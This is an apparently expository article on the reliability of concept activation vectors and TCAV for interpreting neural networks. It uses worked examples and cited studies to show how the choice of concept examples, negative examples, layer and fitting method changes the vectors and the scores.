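# Reliability failures of concept activation vectors

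## How concept activation vectors and TCAV work

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that an analyst learns from example inputs and treats as representing a human concept, such as "striped" or "female". Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses that direction to estimate whether the concept raises the network's score for a given class, for example whether stripes raise an image classifier's score for "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced both in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to improve on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect a prediction, but people still have to guess what those pixels have in common.

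An analyst can apply the method to a trained network without retraining it, and can test concepts that are not in its training labels. In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", as expected, but also that "female" mattered for "apron". They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that points to more advanced disease, and the network often graded mild cases too severely. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

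A TCAV score can prompt a change to a medical model, so it should depend on the model. But it also depends on the images, layer and classifier that the analyst picked, and the more these choices affect the score, the less reliable CAVs are.

### From example images to a vector

An analyst might want to know whether stripes matter for a trained image classifier's "zebra" prediction. The analyst first gathers concept examples, which are photographs of striped things, not necessarily zebras, and then negative examples, which are usually random photographs. Together, the two sets make up the probe dataset. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, uses 120 striped images, several sets of 120 random images, and 50 separate zebra photographs for scoring.

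The analyst runs the probe dataset through the network up to one chosen layer and records the activations there, so each image becomes a list of numbers. In a convolutional network, the layer's output is a grid with many channels at each position, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a single vector. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each vector has 100,352 entries.

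A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. It looks for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive when the activation vector $a$ comes from a concept example and negative otherwise. The boundary is a hyperplane, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it that points towards the concept examples. The separation need not be perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%.

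Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV, so obtaining a "striped" vector is no evidence that the network has learned stripes. With a few hundred images in a space of a hundred thousand dimensions, a great many hyperplanes can separate the concept images from the comparison images, and which one the analyst gets depends on the fitting rule.

### Ways of computing the vector

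The original code fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*). An SVM's boundary is fitted to have a wide margin on both sides, and only the images at or inside that margin, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. Logistic regression, which the official code also offers, fits the probability that an image is a concept example. Every image affects the result, though images far on the correct side of the boundary have little effect.

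The difference of means needs no classifier training at all. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the concept examples:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{negative}}$$

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) introduce FastCAV, which averages the activations of all the images, subtracts this global mean from the mean of the concept examples, and scales the result to length one. The global mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the vector points the same way as the difference of means. In their tests, FastCAV ran on average 46.4 times faster than an SVM. They show that FastCAV and the SVM agree when both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction and the layer has so many dimensions that nearly every image becomes a support vector. They call these assumptions strong. Where activations vary more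 in some directions than in others, the methods can return different vectors from the same images.

All four assume that one direction is enough to represent a concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops that assumption and lets a concept occupy a region with a curved boundary. Its example uses tigers and zebras, which have stripes, and lions and cows, which don't. A layer can arrange these four classes so that a flat boundary separates each pair of classes, but no flat boundary separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. The paper replaces the TCAV score with the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. This share doesn't use the gradient of the class score, so it measures how much the class and concept overlap in the layer, not how much the concept influences the prediction.

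### From the vector to a score

With a CAV in hand, the analyst turns to the zebra photographs. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations that image $x$ produces at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity score of image $x$ to concept $C$ is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move a tiny distance along the CAV $v_C^l$:

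$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The right-hand side is what the software computes: the gradient of the class score at that image, dotted with the CAV. A positive value means that a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this holds:

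$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0 \right]$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the inputs from class $k$, and the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the sensitivity score is positive and 0 otherwise. A score near 1 means that the concept direction raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that it lowers it. Around 0.5 there is no consistent effect.

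A layer with only two units is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the concept examples have mean activation (3, 1) and the negative examples (1, 1). The difference of means gives the CAV (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0): striped images have more activity in one unit and the same amount in the other. Four zebra photographs have these gradients:

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity score with CAV (2, 0) |
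|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1) | 1.0 |
| B | (0.2, −1) | 0.4 |
| C | (−0.1, 2) | −0.2 |
| D | (0.3, 0) | 0.6 |

Three of the four sensitivity scores are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Scaling the CAV to length one, as Kim and colleagues do, would halve every number in the last column without changing the signs. Image C has the largest gradient of the four, but nearly all of it lies along the unit that the CAV ignores. Its sensitivity score is only −0.1, but it still counts against stripes because the score is negative.

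Now suppose we keep the network, the striped images and the zebras the same but draw a different set of random photographs, with its mean at (1, 0.8). The CAV becomes (2, 0.2), the sensitivity scores become 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the TCAV score rises to 1.0.

A single run is therefore unreliable. Kim and colleagues train the CAV typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of negative examples, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from the neutral value of 0.5 in a t-test. Analysts usually report the average score across runs.

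The TCAV score counts signs, so it also discards the size of each effect, and a perfect score can reflect either a strong effect or a weak one. Captum's zebra tutorial computes the score from gradients accumulated along a path from a baseline, a common variant of the plain gradient. The score for stripes is between 0.98 and 1.0 at all three layers tested, with either of two random sets as negative examples. The tutorial also prints a version based on magnitudes. At one layer, this version drops from 2.20 to 1.08 when the random set changes, while the sign-based score stays at 1.0.

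### Readable, used, correctly named

People draw three different conclusions from CAVs: that a linear classifier can read the concept from the layer, that the network uses the concept for its prediction, and that the vector represents the concept it is labeled with. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. *α-TCAV* (2026), a revision of the TCAV test, separates the first conclusion from the second, and Nicolson and colleagues question the third.

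The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is the evidence that a concept can be read from a layer. Kim and colleagues used this accuracy to estimate where in a network each concept emerges. Colours were easy to read at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. They treat the result as a lower bound, which seems right because a linear classifier can fail to detect a concept that is present in a layer but spread over several clusters, like the stripes of tigers and zebras.

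The sensitivity score gives limited evidence about whether the network uses a concept. It is a derivative at one point, so it describes the effect of a very small step away from the activations the image already has. A positive derivative does not show whether the network would still answer "zebra" if someone removed the stripes from the photograph.

A CAV takes its name from the label on its folder of concept examples. Nicolson and colleagues note that calling a vector "striped" assumes that the word describes it fully, when the same vector may also respond to red. In the original paper, Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and the top three were pinstripes. They took this as a sign that the vector fitted its concept, and they remarked that such rankings can expose biases in the examples. The vector may have picked up suits and ties rather than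 the idea of running a company.

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) uses CAVs to test whether attributes such as gender or first language affect the marks given by two automatic graders of spoken English. Marks from such graders can count towards immigration and employment decisions. One grader applies the language model BERT to transcripts; the other builds on the speech recognition model Whisper and also receives the audio. Because a grader outputs a number instead of a class, the audit replaces the TCAV score with the average cosine distance between the CAV and the gradient of the mark. A distance of 1 means the mark is insensitive to the concept, and a distance below 1 means more of the concept raises the mark.

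For the concept "first language is Dutch", the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.5% on the activations entering Whisper's scoring head, but the distance was 0.96, which means almost no effect. In the last hidden layer of the BERT grader, accuracy was only 65.6% and the distance was 0.52. So the mark was more sensitive to the concept in the layer where the classifier detected it less accurately. In Whisper, gender also had high accuracy (85.0%) and a distance close to no effect (1.02). Overfitting may have inflated these accuracies, because they were measured on the training speakers and the Whisper layer has 2,048 dimensions for 1,657 speakers, but the low distance in BERT doesn't depend on the accuracies.

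Labroo and colleagues interpret BERT's distance of 0.52 for Dutch speakers as reflecting an imbalance in the training data, where Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points above everyone else on a six-point scale. A vector that separates them from other speakers will almost inevitably pick up some English proficiency, which a grader is supposed to reward, so the figure may not indicate bias in their favour. Labroo and colleagues also computed the vector using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of mostly zero entries. The distance for Dutch in the same BERT layer rose from 0.52 to 0.92, a value that would have given an auditor little reason to investigate.

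### What the analyst chooses

A TCAV score depends on other decisions besides how to compute the vector. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), a study of networks that detect skin cancer, reports all of its decisions, so it is useful to compare with the original paper and the tutorial.

| Choice | Kim and colleagues | Captum | *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* |
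|---|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | As few as 30 images from a search engine | 120 texture images | 60 or 100 images per set |
| Negative examples | Random images, or images of rival concepts | 120 random ImageNet images | Other images from the same pool |
| Layer | All layers of one network, the last three of another | Three layers | Two layers per network |
| Classifier | Linear, an SVM by default | Linear, fitted by stochastic gradient descent | Logistic regression |
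| Related concepts tested | For zebras: dotted, zigzagged | Dotted, zigzagged | Seven skin-lesion concepts in all |
| Runs | Typically 500 | Four random sets | 20, with new concept and negative examples each time |
| Significance test | t-test against 0.5 | t-test against the scores of the random sets | Welch t-test against runs on random images only, corrected for seven concepts |

The analyst also has to decide how far to trust the concept examples, which someone may have altered by accident or on purpose, and whether to first test the procedure on a network where the right answer is known. Kim and colleagues ran such a test with networks trained on pictures that had captions written into them.

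## How the choice of concept examples changes the vector

Two analysts who want a vector for "chair" will rarely start from the same photographs of chairs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned vectors for the same concepts from two different image collections, using the same trained network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two vectors for a concept were usually close to perpendicular.

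### One network, two image collections

The collections were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both have labels for the objects in each image. For each collection, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 32 common concepts, such as "chair", "sky" and "person", using the activations in the network's penultimate layer. They trained on 60% of the images, used 20% to choose the strength of regularization, and tested on the rest.

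They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. The mean was 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal, so both sets of vectors would pass the usual accuracy check. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some of the results:

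| Concept | AUC, ADE20k (%) | AUC, Pascal (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| Tree | 96.8 | 89.2 | 0.172 |
| Table | 93.4 | 93.5 | 0.060 |
| Chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 0.087 |

The average similarity is given as 0.078 in the paper's text but 0.087 in its table. The 32 individual values in the supplement have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is probably the median.

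A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, but even unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.044 for the 512 units in this layer. Twelve of the 32 concepts have cosines within 0.044 of zero, so their two vectors are no more alike than random directions typically are. The average cosine is about twice the random level, which is very unlikely to happen by chance across 32 concepts. The two vectors for a concept therefore tend to be slightly similar.

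Random directions are only a rough baseline, because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. A better baseline would be the similarity between two "chair" vectors learned from separate halves of ADE20k, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report it. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from switching datasets and how much comes from fitting 512 weights to a limited number of images.

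Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. However, "dog" isn't one of the 32 concepts. "Chair" is, and chairs appear in similar shares of the two collections, 16.7% of ADE20k images and 13.5% of Pascal images. Those shares amount to roughly 2,000 and 800 training images, far more than most analysts collect, yet the cosine for "chair" is only 0.034. So neither a large difference in frequency nor a shortage of examples seems to explain the result for chairs.

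The content of the photographs may matter more. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The negative examples also changed, because each classifier contrasted the concept with other images from the same source. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing the whole probe dataset, and the concept examples account for an unknown part of that effect.

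### Whether different vectors give different scores

A low cosine similarity doesn't establish that the TCAV scores would differ. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports TCAV scores for the two sets of vectors.

Many directions can separate the same images. Suppose a layer has two units that both become active whenever a chair is in view. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both pick out chairs perfectly, although their cosine similarity is 0. If the gradient of a class score is (0.5, 0.3), both vectors have a positive sensitivity score. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.3), an analyst using (1, 0) finds that chairs raise the class score, while an analyst using (0, 1) finds that they lower it.

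Only a linear step separates the layer that Ramaswamy and colleagues used from the class scores, so the gradient for a given class is the same for every image. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a single CAV in such a layer always gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. For a given class, two vectors for the same concept would therefore get either the same score or opposite scores.

If a class's gradient pointed in a random direction, two concept vectors at an angle $\theta$ would give sensitivity scores of the same sign with probability $1 - \theta/180°$, which at 85 degrees is 53%, barely above chance. But real gradients aren't random with respect to the concept. The network has learned to tell bedrooms from other scenes, and two vectors for "bed" may both point somewhat towards "bedroom" even if they have little else in common. I expect the vectors to disagree mostly on classes that are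 less closely related to the concept.

The paper does compare explanations for its other two methods, and the results fit that expectation. One method predicts the network's output from the concept labels and lists the concepts with the largest weights. For eight of the ten scene classes shown, the ADE20k and Pascal lists share exactly one concept, often an obvious one such as "bed" for bedrooms, "car" for car showrooms or "tree" for tree farms. "Dog" is among the top concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k, and the two lists for ice hockey arenas don't overlap.

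The other method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with the concept that best matches the image regions where it is active. With the two collections, it gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the supplement. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Both labels could be correct, since a neuron can respond to several concepts, but only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both.

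There is also some evidence that TCAV scores can follow a similar pattern across classes when the vector changes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) computed vectors for "dog" with several fitting methods and calculated their TCAV scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some methods gave consistently higher scores than others, but the scores rose and fell together across classes, with clearly positive sensitivity for the dog breeds. The experiment varied the fitting method and not the photographs, so it only shows that different vectors can produce similar rankings of classes. Computing TCAV scores from both the ADE20k and the Pascal vectors, at a layer further from the output, would directly test whether changing the photographs changes the scores.

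Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they offer a way to check the resemblance. They replaced the network's final layer with one trained on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. It had access to all 512 features, so an explanation built from a short list of labelled concepts should do no better. The match rate was 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on images much like its training data. The advice is hard to follow because, as they acknowledge, few large image collections have concept labels.

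### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Labelled collections also determine which concepts an analyst can test, and some of those concepts are hard to detect. Attributing the prediction "bathroom" to a toilet implies that the network detects the toilet and uses it to recognize the room. That would be odd if the network were better at recognizing bathrooms than toilets.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for concepts on features from a ResNet18. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when the images a classifier ranks highest contain the concept. Because precision depends on how common a concept is, they adjusted the scores for concepts and scene classes to the same frequency, one image in 365. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes.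 For a dataset of birds, with scores adjusted to a frequency of one image in 200, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether explanations rely on the few concepts that are easy to learn. For each of ten scene classes, they examined the five most important concepts according to a method that splits a class score into contributions from concept vectors. In every class, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

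These low figures are compatible with the high AUCs in the ADE20k and Pascal comparison. If one image in 365 contains the concept and the classifier has an AUC of 92%, it will on average rank about 29 of the other 364 images above the one that contains the concept. Analysts usually train CAVs on similar numbers of concept and negative examples, and this weakness hardly affects accuracy on such balanced sets.

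Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation based on it to be correct, though this isn't sufficient. The requirement seems too strict for concepts that work in combination. If a network had five independent cues for a bathroom, each right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. The toilet could be one of those cues and still be harder to recognize than the room. But a poorly learned concept does weaken the case for naming the vector after it, since other features the concept examples share may determine much of the vector's direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make versions of an image with and without the concept and checking whether the prediction changes, which would test the concept's influence without relying on a vector.

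### Where the concept appears in the image

Concept examples can all show the concept in the same position. In a convolutional layer, the CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position. If the photographs chosen as examples of "striped" always have the stripes on the right, the classifier can concentrate its weights there. The result is a vector for "stripes on the right", which the analyst will label "striped".

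Nicolson and colleagues call this spatial dependence. By their definition, a vector $v$ is spatially dependent with respect to two locations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ if

$$a_{\mu_1} \cdot v > a_{\mu_2} \cdot v$$

for all activations $a_{\mu_1}$ from images with the concept at the first location and all activations $a_{\mu_2}$ from images with it at the second. To see where a vector's weights lie, they fold it back into the shape of the grid and compute its length at each position:

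$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{ijd}^2}$$

A CAV's spatial norm at a position is the length of its weight vector there. Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, and a CAV has weights (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. Its spatial norms are 5 and 0. The gradient on the right doesn't affect the sensitivity score, so the TCAV score leaves out that half of the image.

Nicolson and colleagues tested the effect on scores using Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes with known class rules. They trained a network on classes that included "striped triangles on the left", then learned vectors from examples of stripes on the left, on the right and anywhere. For that class, the left and unrestricted vectors had high TCAV scores, but the score for the right vector often didn't differ significantly from that of random CAVs. An analyst whose examples all had stripes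 on the right could therefore wrongly conclude that stripes don't matter to the class.

The same effect can be used to test translation invariance, the property that a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. A difference between the left and right scores is evidence against invariance for that concept and class. The scores can differ only if the layer's activations depend on where the concept is and the class score responds differently to activations at different positions. A general test of the network wouldn't identify which concept and class are affected.

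The Elements classes had location built into their rules, so a difference was expected. Nicolson and colleagues also found differences in a network trained on ImageNet. They made two versions of a concept's vector, one from examples showing only the edges of each photograph and one from examples showing only the middle, with the rest greyed out. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the random baseline with one version and below it with the other. Greying out part of a photograph also changes how much of the concept is visible, so location may not be the only cause. In preliminary tests on a vision transformer, which has no convolutional grid, scores also varied with location, though less than in a ResNet-50. Spatial norms can't be used to display the effect in the transformer.

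Averaging over runs can hide spatial dependence in individual concept activation vectors. For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that each run had an uneven pattern of spatial norms that changed with the negative examples, but the average over many runs was nearly uniform. The hidden dependence matters if a single run's vector is later used on its own.

Randomly flipping the concept and negative images can reduce a bias towards one side. In a skin-lesion classifier, flipping improved the accuracy of the vectors for dark borders, although their spatial norms remained lopsided. *Probing the Probes* used a stricter remedy, making the vector itself translation-invariant. The constant gaps between fitting methods then disappeared, and the methods' TCAV scores became very similar. Translation invariance would be wrong for a concept such as "dark corners", where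 position is part of the meaning.

Spatial dependence in this sense can't explain the low similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors. ResNet18 averages activations over all positions before its penultimate layer's output, so those vectors had no separate weights for the left and right sides of the image.

### How many concept examples are enough

Collecting more concept examples makes the vector less dependent on which ones the analyst picked. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by drawing concept sets of different sizes from the same pool while keeping the procedure for the negative examples fixed. Larger concept sets generally gave more stable vectors and sensitivity scores in all four settings they tested: images, tabular data, text, and a model that combines images and text. The stability of TCAV scores improved less predictably, because an image with a sensitivity score near zero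 can switch sign after a tiny change in the vector.

For the difference of means, the effect of set size follows from a short formula. If the analyst draws $M$ concept examples and $N$ negative examples independently, the total variance of the vector is

$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of the concept and negative activations, summed over all units. Wenkmann and Garreau's main analysis treats the concept examples as fixed, which leaves only the second term. *α-TCAV* treats both sets as random.

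Negative examples are easy to collect, but adding more of them doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the concept set. Suppose both variances equal 1 and there are 50 examples of each kind. The total variance is then 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Increasing the negative examples a hundredfold, to 5,000, only about halves it, to 0.0202. Doubling both sets to 100 reduces it slightly more, to 0.02.

The standard repeated runs change only the negative examples, so they don't measure how much the scores vary with the choice of concept examples. The scores can agree closely across runs even if another set of photographs of stripes would have given a different result. Redrawing the concept examples in each run, as the melanoma audit did, includes this variation.

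Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept. They based this on classifier accuracy, so using 60 examples doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score. They also enlarged the concept and random sets together, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the concept examples. Many concepts have fewer than 60 examples, and Wenkmann and Garreau put the average in Broden at about 50.

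Wenkmann and Garreau also warn that a larger set of examples can still represent the concept badly. Adding photographs from the same source reduces the variation between samples but doesn't remove the source's peculiarities. With enough chair photographs from Pascal, an analyst would get a very stable vector for chairs as they appear in Pascal, but it could still be nearly perpendicular to the chair vector from ADE20k.

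## How the negative examples define the concept

A vector for "chair" points towards chairs and away from whatever the negative examples show. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) calls every CAV relative because it runs from a negative concept to a positive one. Computing the vector as a difference of means removes what the positive and negative examples have in common and keeps everything else, including features nobody meant to test. If every chair photograph shows a room and most negative examples show landscapes, the vector combines "chair" with "indoors".

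Nicolson and colleagues noticed a similar mixture in Elements, where each object has a single colour. The vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green", and vectors for different colours often had negative cosine similarities. They attribute this to the network, which they think encodes colours that can't occur together in opposing directions. But the negative examples are enough to produce the pattern. Suppose the network represents $k$ colours in perpendicular directions $e_1, \dots, e_k$ of equal length, and the negative examples contain all the colours in equal shares. The difference of means then gives

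$$v_i = e_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j, \qquad \cos(v_i, v_j) = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The cosine is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the six-colour version of Elements than in the three-colour one, and they also suspect that the number of alternatives is the reason. So a negative cosine between "red" and "blue" isn't good evidence about how the network arranges colours.

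A concept vector computed without negative examples still depends on a contrast. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes a variant that averages only the concept examples, to reduce the influence of the random images. This is the same as taking a difference of means with the negative mean set to zero, an activation that real photographs may never produce. In many layers activations are never negative, so the averages of any two sets of photographs tend to point in similar directions. For example, two concepts with means (6, 5) and (4, 5) would get vectors with a cosine of 0.98, although only the first unit distinguishes them.

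### Why opposite concepts can get similar vectors

Suppose a layer has two units. Images of regular blood vessels in a skin lesion have mean activation (1, 0), and images of irregular vessels have (−1, 0). If the negative examples average (0, 0), the difference of means gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their cosine is −1, as it should be for opposites. Now suppose the analyst uses images without any vessels as negative examples, and these average (0, 3). The vectors become (1, −3) and (−1, −3), with cosine

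$$\frac{(1)(-1) + (-3)(-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

The concept examples are the same as before. The vectors are similar because both kinds of vessel image differ from the vessel-free images in the same way, and that difference contributes −3 to each vector.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the two concept means, $m$ the midpoint between them, and $n$ the mean of the negative examples. Then

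$$(\mu_1 - n) \cdot (\mu_2 - n) = \lVert m - n \rVert^2 - \left\lVert \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2} \right\rVert^2$$

The cosine is positive whenever the negative mean is farther from the midpoint than the concept means are. In the example, those distances are 3 and 1.

The TCAV scores can change as well. If the gradient of the melanoma score is (0.4, −0.5), the first pair of vectors has sensitivity scores of 0.4 and −0.4, so regular vessels raise the melanoma score and irregular ones lower it. With the vessel-free negative examples, the sensitivity scores are 1.9 and 1.1, so both concepts raise it. Both calculations are correct, but the second regular-vessel vector represents a change from no vessels to regular vessels, which is mostly the appearance of vessels, so it would be a mistake to label it "regular". Subtracting the irregular vector from the regular one gives (2, 0) with either set of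 negative examples, so the comparison between regular and irregular vessels doesn't depend on them.

Training two CAVs with the same negative images makes them more similar still. Suppose an analyst contrasts two batches of random photographs with the same third batch, all of equal size. The batches differ only by sampling error, and the third batch contributes the same error to both vectors. That shared error makes up half of each vector's variance, so in a layer with many dimensions the cosine similarity between the vectors will be close to 0.5, although neither represents anything. When Nicolson and colleagues compare concepts, they avoid this by averaging only over pairs of CAVs trained with different random sets.

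### Regular and irregular features in skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues encountered the problem when they re-examined a 2023 study of skin cancer diagnosis, in which Yan and colleagues used CAVs at a single layer of a network. The study's images aren't public and it is unclear which negative examples it used, so Nicolson and colleagues set up a similar experiment. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images.

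The concept examples came from derm7pt, a set of lesion images in which experts labelled 12 clinical concepts. For each feature, such as streaks or vascular structures, the label is regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three more concepts by hand: dark corners, dark borders and the presence of a ruler. These have nothing to do with the disease, but a network could have learned to rely on them. The researchers used 70 images per concept and trained 30 vectors for each concept, each with a different random seed for the negative examples.

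With random negative examples, the classifiers for the medical concepts had accuracies of 50 to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Nicolson and colleagues then switched to images labeled "absent", and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. The classifiers for the three confounders reached 80 to 90%, and they attributed this to the simplicity of those concepts. Yan and colleagues had also found lower accuracy for the medical concepts.

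Random images can contain the concept, which lowers accuracy even if the network represents the concept perfectly. If a share $p$ of the negative examples contains it and the positive and negative sets are the same size, a perfect detector is right only $1 - p/2$ of the time. But 70% of the random images would have to contain the concept for this alone to lower accuracy to 65%. That can't be true of both the regular and the irregular version of a feature, since the two exclude each other. So the layers probably don't represent these concepts in a way that a linear classifier can easily detect.

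The problem was not visible in the TCAV scores, which were similar with either kind of negative example and, for many medical concepts, consistent across layers. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the network reasons somewhat like a human expert.

Nicolson and colleagues then compared the vectors with each other. Regular and irregular versions of a feature should have dissimilar vectors, but with "absent" negative examples the two were often most similar to each other. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with every other concept's vector. The pattern disappeared with random negative examples. They suspect the shared negative set caused it, since both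 vectors contrast vascular structures with the same kind of image. They cite an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues in support, but that experiment also changed the concept examples. The comparison by Nicolson and colleagues is better evidence because only the negative examples differ.

They conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores, because the random negative examples gave inaccurate classifiers and the "absent" ones gave vectors that don't match their labels. The second judgement may be a little harsh. The vectors for regular and irregular vessels have a cosine similarity of only 0.11, and some similarity is expected when both are contrasted with "absent", since both involve vessels. But a high score for "irregular vascular structures" could reflect the presence of vessels rather than their irregularity. Training a vector directly on irregular against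 regular examples would remove that ambiguity.

It is less clear why the scores agreed so well across the two negative sets. Both sets of vectors may have picked up the diagnosis. Atypical features are signs of melanoma, so the concept examples would include more melanomas than either negative set, and the gradient of the malignant score probably points partly towards melanomas. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* guards against this in one design by taking some of the concept and negative examples only from benign lesions, so that the diagnosis can't separate them.

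The confounders looked more trustworthy. The vector for dark corners had its largest weights in the corners of the grid in earlier layers, though the vector for dark borders had its largest weights mainly at the top. Randomly flipping the probe images made the vectors for dark borders, dark corners and the ruler more accurate. The confounders' TCAV scores then differed significantly from those of random CAVs in more layers.

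The new scores still didn't settle whether the network relies on the confounders. The evidence that dark corners had an influence was weak, and results varied widely between runs. The ruler's score was above the random baseline in layer 3.4, suggesting that a ruler raises the melanoma score, but below it in the later layer 4.2, suggesting the opposite. The classifiers' accuracies in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so they gave no reason to prefer either result.

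### Choosing the negative examples

An analyst can choose between several kinds of negative example, and each gives the vector a different meaning. Suppose a layer has three units, which respond to stripes, to dots and to close-up views. The concept examples are close-ups of striped cloth, with mean activation (1, 0, 1). The difference of means then depends on the negative examples as follows:

| Negative examples | Mean activation | Vector for "striped" | What the vector contrasts |
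|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.1, 0.9) | Striped close-ups with typical photographs |
| Photographs labelled "not striped" | (0, 0.1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1, 0.9) | Striped close-ups with ordinary unstriped scenes |
| Close-ups of dotted cloth | (0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | Stripes with dots |
| The same cloth without stripes | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Stripes with no stripes |
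| Cut-outs showing other concepts | (0, 0.3, 1) | (1, −0.3, 0) | Stripes with a mixture of other details |

In *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a theoretical analysis, Wenkmann and Garreau note that random images are usually easy to obtain. They draw theirs uniformly from the network's training set, so their vectors show how the concept examples differ from a typical training image, and collecting more random images doesn't change that contrast.

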